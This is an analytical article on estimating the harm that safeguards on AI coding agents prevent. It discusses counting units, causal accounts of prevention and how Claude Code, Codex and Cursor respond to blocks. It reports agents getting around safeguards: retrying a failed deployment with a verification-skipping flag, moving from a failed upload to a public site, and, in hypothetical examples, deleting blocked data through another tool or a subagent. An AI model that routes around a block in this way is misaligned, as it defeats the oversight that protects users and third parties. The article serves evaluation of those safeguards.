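# Defining what a blocked agent action would have caused when the agent retries or finds another route

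## What happens when an agent's action is blocked, and what is never observed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Companies commonly run agents behind a safeguard, which is any check that can stop an action before it runs: a fixed rule, a second model that reviews each command, or a person who clicks "approve". A block is one refusal by the safeguard to run one proposed action. Blocks are meant to prevent harm, and the people who build, buy or regulate agents want to know how much harm they prevent. The answer depends on a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the safeguard had decided differently. Nobody can observe that outcome because the blocked action did not run, so there is no deleted file to count or leaked password to trace.

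A count of blocks is easy to produce and is often used in place of the missing figure. It would be a tolerable substitute if a block ended the agent's attempt, but the agent is usually still running after a block and still has its task and its other tools.

### From proposal to result

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as a shell command. This call is only a proposed action until the safeguard passes it. The harness then runs it and adds the output to the text from which the model produces its next proposal. A run is everything from the start of the task to its end. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to improve harnesses from records of past failures, lists what the record of a run contains: the task, the context given to the model, its responses,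 its tool calls, what the tools returned, the harness's own decisions and the final answer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an everyday case adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches are on the user's machine, and remote branches are on a server shared with colleagues.) The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

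In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Listing branches changes nothing, so that command runs immediately, but the deletion goes to the classifier. If the classifier allows it, the server removes the branches and the agent receives the output. If the classifier blocks it, the branches stay and the agent receives a refusal instead of the output. The agent then chooses its next action. It might retry by issuing the same command, slightly reworded. It might reroute, for example by deleting the same branches through the hosting service's web interface. It might choose a safe alternative and remove only the old local branches, or it might stop and ask the user.

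Only some proposed actions reach the check. In Claude Code, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so even a complete log of blocks covers a selected part of what the agent did.

### The missing outcome

Suppose the classifier blocks the branch deletion. One of those branches may have held a colleague's unfinished work that existed nowhere else, or all of them may have been years old and already merged into the main code. The server might also have had its own protection switched on and refused the command. The log is consistent with each of these possibilities. If the command had run, its output would have largely settled which was true.

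A block is weak evidence that the action would have caused damage. According to Anthropic, the classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. A block therefore indicates missing permission, and many unauthorised actions would have done no damage.

Statisticians know this difficulty from other fields, and Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named it in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A judge learns whether a defendant returns for the court date only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model has to predict, and these labels are selective because the decisions under study determine which cases get one. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer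 sees the job performance only of the candidates it hired.

The rate of harm among allowed actions is a poor guide to what blocked actions would have done, because the allowed actions are not a random sample. Suppose a team finds that one in fifty of the deletions its safeguard allowed did damage. If the safeguard works, the deletions it blocked were more dangerous, and that rate is too low for them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a harder problem, in which some cases have no real chance of ever getting a label, such as defendants whom the law makes ineligible for bail. The same problem arises with safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company designed its classifier never to approve a category of actions that includes sending code or secrets to an outside party. The only allowed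 cases of that kind to learn from are the classifier's mistakes.

Logs are also more useful for evaluating a stricter safeguard than a looser one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When the system would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the company could check the repayment record. When the system would have made a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Likewise, a team can run a stricter safeguard over a log of allowed actions and see which harmful ones it would have blocked, but a log of past blocks doesn't show how much damage a looser safeguard would let in.

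What the data do support is a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose statistical framework D'Amour explains, take the refused cases that a new system would accept and suppose first that all of them turn out badly, then that all of them turn out well. Say that a safeguard has reviewed 1,000 proposals, that a looser version would pass 30 of those it blocked, and that the company counts a needless block as one fifth as bad as a harmful action let through. If all 30 were harmful, the change costs 30 units. If all 30 were harmless, it saves 6. The width of the range, 36 in 1,000, equals

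(1 + ℓ) × Pr(blocked now, allowed under the new rule),

where ℓ is the relative cost of a needless block, here 0.2. More data of the same kind will not narrow it. The only remedies are to let some of those actions run or to assume something about them.

### Why an agent is unlike a borrower

The framework writes Y(d) for the outcome of a case under decision d, with d = 0 for the favourable decision and d = 1 for refusal. In the lending example, Y(0) is 1 if the borrower would default and 0 if the borrower would repay. Nobody can default on a loan that the lender never made, so Y(1) has a known fixed value. The analysis therefore ignores Y(1) and deals only with the uncertainty about Y(0).

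With an agent, Y(1) is no longer fixed. Let Y be 1 if the colleague's branches are gone by the end of the run and 0 if they survive. The harm the block prevented is Y(0) − Y(1). Y(0) and Y(1) can each be 0 or 1, so there are four possible cases.

| If the safeguard had allowed the deletion | After the block | Y(0) | Y(1) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches lost | Agent stops | 1 | 0 | 1 |
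| Branches lost | Agent deletes them another way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Branches survive | Agent stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Branches survive | Agent deletes them another way | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A log that contains the block records only the second column, so the first and third rows look the same in it, as do the second and fourth.

An incident at Anthropic comes close to the case in the last row. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and the upload failed. It then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. An ordinary failure, rather than a block, had led the agent from a harmless action to a dangerous one. In another of the company's examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent issued it again with a flag that skips verification. These are anecdotes that a company chose to tell about its own product, so they show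 that agents do this but not how often. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a reason to expect it: developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

Defendants and borrowers can also respond to refusals. A refused borrower may apply to another lender, but that happens days later and another company records it, so the first lender can reasonably treat its own case as closed. An agent, by contrast, may make its next proposal within seconds, in the same log, and often would not have made it if the safeguard had allowed the previous one.

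This violates an assumption of the standard analysis. As D'Amour states it, the outcome of a case may depend only on the decision applied to that case, not on decisions about other cases or on how the decision was reached. If each proposed action counts as a case, both parts of the assumption fail. The outcome of the second proposal depends on the decision about the first. How the safeguard refuses also matters, because the agent receives the reason along with the refusal. If two safeguards block the same command, but one gives only a rule name and the other gives a full explanation, the agent may do different things next.

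A stricter safeguard is easy to test on old loans but harder to test on old agent runs. The log shows what an allowed action did, but if the stricter safeguard had blocked that action, the agent would have continued from a refusal, and the rest of the recorded run would no longer apply. Existing theory partly handles this. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a whole pool of cases that shifts in response to a decision-maker's published model, with outcomes observed only for accepted cases. An agent's response is more local, because it comes from the same case moments later.

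An analyst can often find what an agent did after a block a few lines further down the same log, whereas a lender would have to search other firms' records to learn what a rejected applicant did next.

### What Claude Code, Codex and Cursor do after a block

The makers of these three coding agents all chose to hand the refusal back to the agent and let it go on working.

In Claude Code, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. In most sessions, the reason given is just the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of November 2026. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user before it acts, and users cannot change either limit.

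Anthropic has changed what happens when there is no user to ask, as in a script that runs overnight. The engineering post describes ending the process at that point. By November 2026, the documented behaviour was that the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working. On 6 November, Anthropic also added an optional setting for terminal sessions that makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise wait for a person's answer and then continue the turn. Both changes make it more likely that a run continues after a block.

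Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a confined set of files and network permissions, and asks for approval to act outside it. In the version OpenAI's *Auto-review* described in May 2026, a separate reviewer agent can approve or deny these requests. After a denial, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's rationale and a firmer instruction than Claude Code's. The agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten within the last fifty reviews. Anything other than a denial resets the consecutive count, so an agent whose requests are sometimes approved can be denied well over three times before the turn ends. According to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review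 shortly before 7 August 2026, so these details may have changed.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also returns an explanation when it blocks an action. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the agent can use this explanation to narrow the action, choose a different tool or leave out the risky step. According to Cursor's *run modes*, the user gets an approval prompt if the agent still considers the action sensible after the classifier objects. This disagreement between two models can bring in a person before any count of denials does.

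Such rules affect which attempts and blocks can be counted. When Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row, there is no record of what the agent would have tried next on its own. Without a user, the same agent on the same task may now be blocked many more times than when Claude Code ended the process, even though the danger is the same. Claude Code also refuses an action when the server that should review it returns no verdict, so some denials do not reflect a judgement.

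Repeated blocks are also hard to interpret because they can have different causes. The engineering post presents the limits of three and twenty as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems, which would make most of them false alarms. The number of blocks alone does not show which explanation applies to a given run. A block is also not always final. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code user can open the list of recent denials and mark one for retry. Codex lets the user approve one further attempt at the exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse.

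Designers sometimes expect a blocked agent to try again. Claude Code's classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder when the command names the folder only through a variable whose value isn't available to the classifier. The agent can clear that block by reissuing the command with the actual path written out. If the path belongs to a scratch folder, the first deletion would have done little harm. If it belongs to something the user needed and the classifier wrongly allows the second command, the agent deletes the files a few seconds later than it would have without the block, and the log contains one block and one deletion. When the agent retries, it is therefore unclear what the first block prevented.

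## Whether to count harm by action, by series of attempts or by whole run

The unit used to count prevented harm can determine whether a log looks like a success or a failure. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a database that several teams share. The agent assumes that a table holding another team's data is unused and issues a shell command to delete it. The safeguard blocks the command. The agent then opens the database's admin console in its browser and deletes the table there. The safeguard allows this because it does not recognise the click as a deletion.

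An analyst who counts proposed actions finds that the safeguard blocked one of two harmful proposals. An attempt series is a first proposal and all later ones aimed at the same harmful outcome, here the loss of the table. Counting by attempt series gives one failure, and so does counting by run. If the agent went on to email a customer list to an outsider, the run would contain two attempt series, because the email is aimed at a different harmful outcome.

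| Unit | Count in the example | What the count shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 2 harmful proposals, 1 blocked | How often the safeguard recognises a harmful proposal | Whether the table survived |
| Attempt series | 1 series, ending in loss | Whether the agent reached this harmful outcome | Harm that builds up from steps with no harmful aim |
| Run | 1 run, 1 table lost | The total damage by the end of the task | Which block, if any, made a difference |

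### What an action count is good for

A safeguard decides on one proposed action at a time, so the action is the natural unit for testing its decisions. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model that judges each proposed call safe or unsafe before it runs, based on the user's request, the tool descriptions and the run so far. An auditor can show a person the same material and ask whether they agree with the model's judgement, and neither of them needs to know what happened next.

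Zheng and colleagues also tested how well guard models judge completed runs, and models that did well on runs or on single actions did not always do well on the other. AgentDoG, an open guard model, averaged 74.1% accuracy on completed runs but only 52.5% on single actions. Another, TS-Guard, averaged 71.5% on runs and 84.0% on actions. The run and action tests used different cases, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole difference. Still, a buyer should not assume that a guard model's accuracy on actions also applies to runs.

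Action counts also include attempts that never do any damage. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, make transfers in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. The requests were ordinary and involved no attacker, though some added a difficulty such as a calculation or a claim of urgency. The researchers ran each prompt without tools, then in a "Soft World" that recorded forbidden transfers but let them go through, and then in a "Hard World" that blocked them.

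Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but with tools it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of Hard World scenarios on the prompts that required arithmetic. The design assumes that the Hard World detects every prohibited action, so those scenarios would record no losses. The attempt rate shows a tendency that would matter as soon as the block failed or the agent found an unguarded tool.

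On the same kind of prompt, Llama completed forbidden transfers in 41% of Soft World scenarios. Yu and colleagues take the gap between 82% and 41% to be the share of unsafe intentions that enforcement suppressed. But enforcement cannot explain the lower figure, because the Soft World lets violations through. Prevented harm is the harm expected without the safeguard minus the harm expected with it. On these figures, a perfect block could have prevented violations in at most 41 of every 100 scenarios, half the number in which it would have blocked something.

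Even that calculation assumes the two rates are accurate, and they are hard to reconcile. The models ran with no randomness and, by the paper's account, received identical prompts and observations in both worlds. Llama's first proposal should therefore have been the same in each, and a transfer that the Hard World blocked should have gone through in the Soft World. The paper attributes the difference to "execution constraints or environmental enforcement" without showing how either could operate in the Soft World. It also reports the sample inconsistently, as 50 scenarios per condition in one place and 100 in another. The study is decent evidence that these models attempt forbidden transfers in a simulated bank, but the gap between its two rates is not an estimate of prevented harm.

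### Why damage belongs to the run

Counting harm by action can miss a violation spread across several actions. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the agent in the Soft World was asked to move $2,000 and sent two transfers of $1,000. Each was within the cap, but together they broke the rule against splitting. A safeguard that only compared each transfer with the cap would pass both, and its action count would include no harmful proposals.

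*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each step can look routine, but by the end the agent has exposed a confidential document. The paper marks the first hazard step in such a run, which is the earliest step whose action would trigger the harmful outcome if carried out. Its guard scores both the danger of the next action and the risk that has built up so far. The paper reports that the guard intervened before the first hazard step in 96.3% of the unsafe runs in which risk built up over many steps.

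A reviewer who looked only at the blocked action would call many of those interventions false alarms, because moving a file between folders does no harm. Whether an intervention prevented anything depends on the rest of the run. DreamGuard's published procedure stops at the first intervention, so the 96.3% measures warnings that came in time, not how many files would have stayed private if the agent had continued after the refusal.

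The run is also the unit that matters to the people harmed, since a team that lost a table has no reason to care which tool the agent used. But a simple count of harmed runs doesn't measure how much harm each run caused. A safeguard that stops ten of eleven separate leaks in a run gets the same score as one that stops none. The rate of harmed runs may also rise when a company starts assigning longer tasks, even if the agent and the safeguard haven't changed, because longer tasks give the agent more chances to do damage.

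### The case for the attempt series

The attempt series is a better main unit for counting prevented harm. It groups the shell command with the console deletion, because both lead to the loss of the same table, and keeps a leaked customer list separate. Each harmful outcome gets one result, however many actions the agent proposed in the series.

The weakness of counting by series is that someone has to describe the outcome, and the description can be too narrow or too broad. If the outcome is "the shell command deletes the table", the console deletion starts a new series and the block counts as a success. If it is "something bad happens to the database", the series includes unrelated accidents. It is better to describe what the affected people would lose, such as the other team's use of the data in that table. That description also covers an agent that empties the table or revokes the team's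 access to it. Counting by series also requires rules for deciding which log entries belong to the same series.

Counting by series can also miss earlier actions that contributed to the harm. In the file-sharing case, the agent may have no harmful aim when it finds and moves the file, so the series may begin only with the public link. A team that counts prevented harm by series should therefore also add up the damage at the end of each run. Action counts remain useful for testing the safeguard's decisions, but the team should not multiply them by an average loss per action and present the result as harm prevented.

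### When another route or another safeguard stands ready

The usual way to test whether an event made a difference is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. This is called the but-for test. In the database example, the block fails the test because the table would be gone if the safeguard had allowed the shell command, and it is gone anyway. Philosophers have studied the but-for test for decades because it gives odd answers when a second cause would produce the same outcome if the first did not.

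Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, sets out the standard problem as a small set of equations. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim dies. If Assassin had not done it, Backup would have. Let A, B and D be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, Backup poisons it and Victim dies. Then

A = 1, B = not A, D = A or B.

Setting A to 0 makes B equal 1, so D is still 1. Victim's death does not depend on Assassin, yet almost everyone would say Assassin killed Victim. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts first and keeps another from acting.

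The database example has the same structure if the safeguard lets the shell command through and the agent would otherwise have used the console. By the but-for test, the shell command did not cause the loss of the team's table, but David Lewis's 1973 theory gives a different answer. Collins explains in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. Such a chain connects the shell command, but not the unused console, to the loss of the table. The shell command therefore caused the loss, and a vendor cannot excuse a missed deletion by saying that the agent would have found another way.

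Under Lewis's theory, the original block still isn't a success, because the table was lost anyway. To credit the block, someone would have to say that the shell deletion it prevented at 10:01 and the console deletion at 10:05 were different events. Philosophers call an event fragile if any change in its timing or manner would make it a different event. Counting harm by action in effect treats harms as fragile. Collins reports two of Lewis's objections to this. The first is that people ordinarily say a seminar was postponed, not that it was cancelled and a different one took its place. The second concerns a man who eats pudding before drinking a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach. If his slower death counts as a different event, then the pudding helped to cause his death. By the same reasoning, a block that merely delayed the loss of the table would be among the causes of that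 loss.

It is also unclear whether a block prevented harm when a second safeguard would have stopped the action anyway. Suppose the agent gives up after the block and the table survives, but the database's own deletion protection would have refused the shell command. Collins, Hall and Paul discuss such cases as preemptive prevention in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, and Collins wrote an article on the subject in 2000. Billy throws a ball at a window and Suzy catches it, while Sally stands behind her, ready to catch it if Suzy misses. Many people say that Suzy saved the window. If a thick brick wall replaces Sally, many find that harder to accept, since the window was never in danger. Collins, Hall and Paul leave the question open and note that the standard solutions to ordinary preemption do not clearly help.

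Pruss (2024), in *Overdetermining causation and prevention*, describes a turtle that wears steel armour over its shell. An arrow glances off the armour, but it would also have glanced off the bare shell without harming the turtle. Pruss holds that the armour caused the arrow to glance off but did not prevent the turtle's death, because preventing a death requires stopping something lethal. By that standard, blocking a deletion prevents no loss if reliable deletion protection would have stopped it anyway.

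In practice the protection is rarely completely dependable, so a probability can replace the yes-or-no verdict. If the database would have refused the command nine times in ten, and the agent stops after the block, the block prevents an expected loss of one tenth of a table.

### What the counterfactual accounts of harm add

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparison into a formula. They choose a default action and compare how well off a person is with how well off the person would have been under that default. If U is the person's utility, the harm of an action is the expected value of

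max{0, U(default) − U(actual)},

and its benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped. Take the block as the action and letting the command run as the default, and let U be 1 if the table survives and 0 if it does not. When the agent then deletes the table through the console, U is 0 either way and the block has no benefit. When the database would have refused the command, U is 1 either way and the benefit is again zero.

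Richens and colleagues also define direct harm, which excludes effects that pass through someone else's reaction. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's total harm is zero because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. Her direct harm is 1 because this calculation holds fixed that Eve stole nothing, so Bob would have kept the clubs if Alice hadn't taken them. For the block, the calculation holds fixed that the database refused nothing, so the table would have been lost if the safeguard had allowed the command. The block therefore has a direct benefit of 1.

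*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than some alternative. The paper's test of causation allows an analyst to hold other facts at their actual values. In one case, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits his body. If the analyst holds fixed that the cannonball killed nobody, Batman would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. In the same way, a shell deletion that the safeguard lets through harms the other team even if the agent would otherwise have used the console.

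Their definition covers harm, and they doubt that benefit is always the reverse of harm, so applying their causal test to a successful block extends it beyond its original use. The result depends on how the analyst models the database's protection. If the model includes the database's refusal as an event, the analyst can hold fixed that no refusal occurred, and the block counts as having saved the table. If the model includes only the setting "deletion protection on", the table stays safe without the block when the analyst holds that setting fixed.

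| Account | Shell command blocked, console deletion succeeds: did the block prevent the loss? | Shell command blocked, database would have refused it: did the block prevent the loss? | Shell command allowed, console available: did the shell command cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No |
| Lewis's causal chains | No | No clear verdict | Yes |
| Richens and colleagues, total | No | No | No |
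| Richens and colleagues, direct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers and colleagues, causal test | No | Yes, if the refusal is an event in the model | Yes |

Under all of the accounts, a block prevents nothing if the agent then reaches the same outcome with another tool, as in the running example. The accounts differ on spare safeguards because they address different questions. A company needs the total difference to find out what it would lose by switching off the safeguard, while an engineer can use the direct difference to find out which layer stopped a command.

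Total differences can mislead when a company has several safeguards. If the agent's safeguard and the database's protection would each have saved the table on its own, switching off one changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though switching off both would lose the table. An analyst should work out what the safeguards prevent together before trying to divide the credit between them.

The choice of default also affects who can be blamed. Beckers and colleagues object that, if harm is measured against a default action, someone who takes the default can never do harm. By that measure, a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has harmed nobody. Likewise, if the default is to allow the command, a safeguard that allows a deletion causes no harm. The loss still counts as residual harm, which is the harm that occurs with the safeguard in place.

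The formula of Richens and colleagues also shows how a single net figure can hide harm done by the safeguard. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but one never kills anyone and the other kills 10% of patients, who would have recovered on their own. The same could happen with blocks. Suppose 50 of 100 attempt series would end in a lost table without a safeguard, and each of two safeguards reduces the losses to 20. With the first safeguard, all 20 tables would have been lost anyway. With the second, 10 of the 20 would have survived if a block had not pushed the agent towards a more destructive tool. Each safeguard prevents 30 losses on balance, but the second does so by preventing 40 and causing 10. Comparing loss rates with and without the safeguard gives only the net 30. Separating the losses prevented from the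 losses caused requires assumptions about what would have happened in each case.

### When to close the count

A run should end when the task ends, which may be well after the software stops. After repeated denials end a Codex turn, for example, the user can type "carry on" and the agent can open the console. An analyst who closes the run at the end of the turn would count the table as saved. Analysts can instead keep the run open until the agent completes the task, the user abandons it or a stated period passes without activity. The cut-off should be later for outcomes than for actions, because an agent can finish at 10:05 after scheduling a job that deletes the table at midnight.

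The cut-off for outcomes also determines whether harm that a block only delays is counted as prevented. In the branch-deletion example, if the shell command would have deleted the table at 10:01 and the console deletion happens at 10:05, Y(0) − Y(1) is 1 for those four minutes and 0 afterwards. An analyst who measures the outcome at 10:04 would report that the block saved the table. The cut-off should be fixed before anyone looks at the results, and it should be late enough for the agent to try again and for scheduled actions to run.

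Delaying a loss can still help. If a backup runs at 10:03, the other team can restore its data after the console deletion but could not have done so after the shell command. In his later theory, set out in *Causation As Influence* (2000) and summarised by Collins, Lewis looked at how far the occurrence, timing and manner of one event depend on those of another. An analyst can likewise record for each series whether the loss occurred, when, and how bad it was, so that the record shows a useful delay without counting it as full prevention.

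Severity needs a scale for the same reason. Suppose that after the block the agent deletes only the older half of the table's rows, and the analyst values this as half the loss. The block then prevented half the harm, and the other half is residual harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more badly. The manufacturer compares the fence with the worse crash. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both. A vendor could likewise compare the partial deletion with the loss of the whole table, and the owners of the data could answer that the agent should have asked first. Their dispute would be over which options to include in the comparison, since they agree on what happened.

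If the agent starts a second agent, called a subagent, and instructs it to do the work, the subagent's actions belong to the same run. A deletion by the subagent also belongs to the original attempt series if it leads to the same loss, because the main agent's instruction helped cause that loss. If the subagent's actions were counted separately, an agent could delegate the deletion, and the main log would contain one block and no damage.

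A user can complete the harm too. After the block, the agent might print the deletion command and suggest that the user run it. If the user does so without knowing that other teams rely on the table, the block has prevented nothing, even though no harmful tool call by the agent succeeded. The analyst should count the loss as residual harm and note that the user took the last step. If the user has authority over the table and checks with the other teams before deleting it, the deletion doesn't count as harm, because nobody loses anything they were entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where waiters don't expect them.

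## Writing down which alternative the block is compared with

Two analysts who agree on the unit and the cut-off can still report different amounts of prevented harm for the same block. One might ask what would have happened if the safeguard had allowed this action but kept checking the rest of the run, while the other asks what would have happened with no safeguard at all. Both questions are reasonable, but their answers can differ when a blocked agent tries again.

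A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug trials, researchers define the estimand before they choose a design or a method of analysis. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, show what can go wrong otherwise. Investigators in an asthma trial analysed their data by intention to treat, which normally means that every patient counts in the group they were assigned to, whatever happens later. But the investigators treated measurements as missing if a patient had already stopped the drug or received rescue treatment, and their statistical model in effect filled the gaps as if neither had happened. The result estimated what the drug's effect would have been if everyone had kept taking it and nobody had needed rescue treatment,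 but a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of prescribing the drug.

A safeguard test that ends every run at the first block and records no harm estimates the effect of a safeguard that shuts the agent down, even if the product on sale lets the agent continue after a block.

### History, proposal, decision and harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an outside contractor whatever is needed to reproduce a bug. The agent proposes to upload a log file to a public file-sharing site. The log contains customer records, and the safeguard blocks the upload.

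The history, h, is everything that has happened in the run so far, including the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, their results and any earlier refusals. The proposed action, a, is the upload. The decision, d, is again 0 for allowing and 1 for blocking. Total harm, Y, is all the harm the run causes between this decision and a fixed horizon, such as midnight the next day.

Y depends on both d and what the safeguard does later. Y(d, on) is the harm by the horizon if the safeguard takes decision d now and keeps working, and Y(d, off) is the harm if it then stops checking. Only one of these four values can occur in any one run. A language model's choices are also partly random, so the same refusal may lead to a retry in one run but not in another. The analyst therefore compares averages. E[Y(1, on) | h, a] is the average harm over all the ways the run could continue after the block,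 given history h and proposal a.

### Why the comparison depends on what the agent proposed

Conditioning on a restricts the comparison to runs in which the agent itself proposed the upload. This matters because an agent that proposes to publish customer records may have read a malicious instruction on a web page or misunderstood who the contractor is, and either would also affect what it does after a refusal. An analyst who instead forced uploads into some ordinary runs and measured the damage could miss that effect.

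*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the general point with a crooked casino. Gamblers choose between two slot machines, and their choice depends on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The machines detect both and pay less to a gambler who plays the one he was inclined to choose. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. Gamblers whom inspectors assign to a machine at random win 30% of the time on either machine, the legal minimum. A gambler who noticed his inclination and played the other machine would win 45% of the time. The inspectors miss this because they don't record which machine each gambler was about to play.

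In that book's notation, the quantity of interest is E[Y_x | X = x′], where x′ is the intended action and x is the one carried out. A safeguard is this kind of rule because it takes the agent's intended action as input and its output determines what runs.

The casino's trick relies on a hidden factor that affects both the choice and the payout. Bareinboim and colleagues show that without such a factor, a player gains nothing by taking the intended action into account. For an agent, the hidden factor may be small, because the model produces its proposal from the text in its context, and an analyst who has all of that text knows most of what shaped the proposal. But logs can be incomplete, for instance if they leave out the model's reasoning. Even with a complete log, the proposal matters because it determines what would run if the safeguard allowed it. It also often stays in the agent's context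 after a block, so the agent continues from text that includes its failed attempt.

### The four comparisons

L is the harm that the upload itself would do if it ran. Y(off) is the harm over a whole run without the safeguard, and Y(on) is the harm over a whole run with it. Neither of these two terms has a decision inside the brackets. Each comparison is an average.

| Comparison | Average of | Decision it informs | Treatment of a retry |
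|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁: the action alone | L | Which blocked proposals a person should review first | Ignores it |
| Δ₂: this decision, safeguard on afterwards | Y(0, on) − Y(1, on) | Whether the safeguard as installed should block proposals like this one | Counts its harm, after the safeguard has had a chance to block it |
| Δ₃: this decision, safeguard off afterwards | Y(0, off) − Y(1, off) | Whether a single checkpoint is worth having | Counts its harm, with no further check |
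| Δ₄: the whole run | Y(off) − Y(on) | Whether to buy, keep or remove the safeguard | Counts its harm, along with every other effect of the safeguard |

The averages for Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are conditional on the history h and the proposal a, so in full Δ₂ is E[Y(0, on) − Y(1, on) | h, a]. Δ₄ starts before the agent has proposed anything, so it averages over tasks instead.

People usually mean Δ₁ when they call a blocked action serious. Under Δ₁, the file counts as safe once the action is blocked, even if the agent emails it to the contractor a minute later. A team that multiplies its number of blocks by an average loss per action is calculating total Δ₁.

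Under Δ₂, the email counts if the safeguard misses it and the contractor had no right to the records. Health researchers make a similar comparison in micro-randomised trials, in which an app decides at random, often hundreds of times per participant, whether to offer something such as a prompt to exercise. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives the formula

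E[Y_t(A₁, …, A_{t−1}, 1) − Y_t(A₁, …, A_{t−1}, 0)],

where the A's are the earlier decisions under the app's target policy and only decision t changes. Researchers call this an excursion effect, because the treatment departs from the policy at one point. Y_t is a short-term outcome, such as whether the participant goes for a walk after the prompt. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the method to outcomes at the end of a study and applies it to the effect of activity prompts on long-term habits. Δ₂ needs a late outcome for the same reason, since a retry can undo within minutes what the block achieved.

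"On" has to mean the safeguard in whatever state the decision leaves it. Codex ends the turn after enough denials, so each block brings the end of the turn closer. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying dependence in AttriGuard, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. In the version they tested, an intervention could change whether a later sensitive call received the ordinary security check. An analyst who assumed that the same check followed every decision would misjudge Δ₂ for that system.

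Δ₃ is for a system with only one checkpoint. A company might require a person to approve the first external transfer in each run and check nothing after that. The value of this checkpoint depends on whether one refusal changes what the agent does.

Δ₄ can be measured without deciding what any single block achieved. In Ahad and colleagues' live test of 14 tasks, AttriGuard reduced the rate of the tracked unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9% when text from outside conflicted with the user's request. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a coding agent with guardrails learned from past failures. Three reviewers classified 300 guarded executions of 100 tasks, recording a safety gain if the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that occurred without them and a safety loss if the guardrails introduced one. In 55 executions, the guardrails also prevented some harmless work that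 the agent could have completed. These individual classifications are less reliable than an average difference would be, because an abnormal action can be absent from a guarded run by chance.

### Why adding up the blocks can count one file twice

A company that has only logs of guarded runs cannot work out Δ₄ by adding up Δ₂ for each block. Suppose the agent proposes the upload, is refused, proposes it again, is refused again and gives up. Without the safeguard, the file would have leaked once, so Δ₄ is 1. At each block, allowing the upload would have leaked the file, while blocking it with the safeguard on did not, so Δ₂ is 1 both times and the sum is 2.

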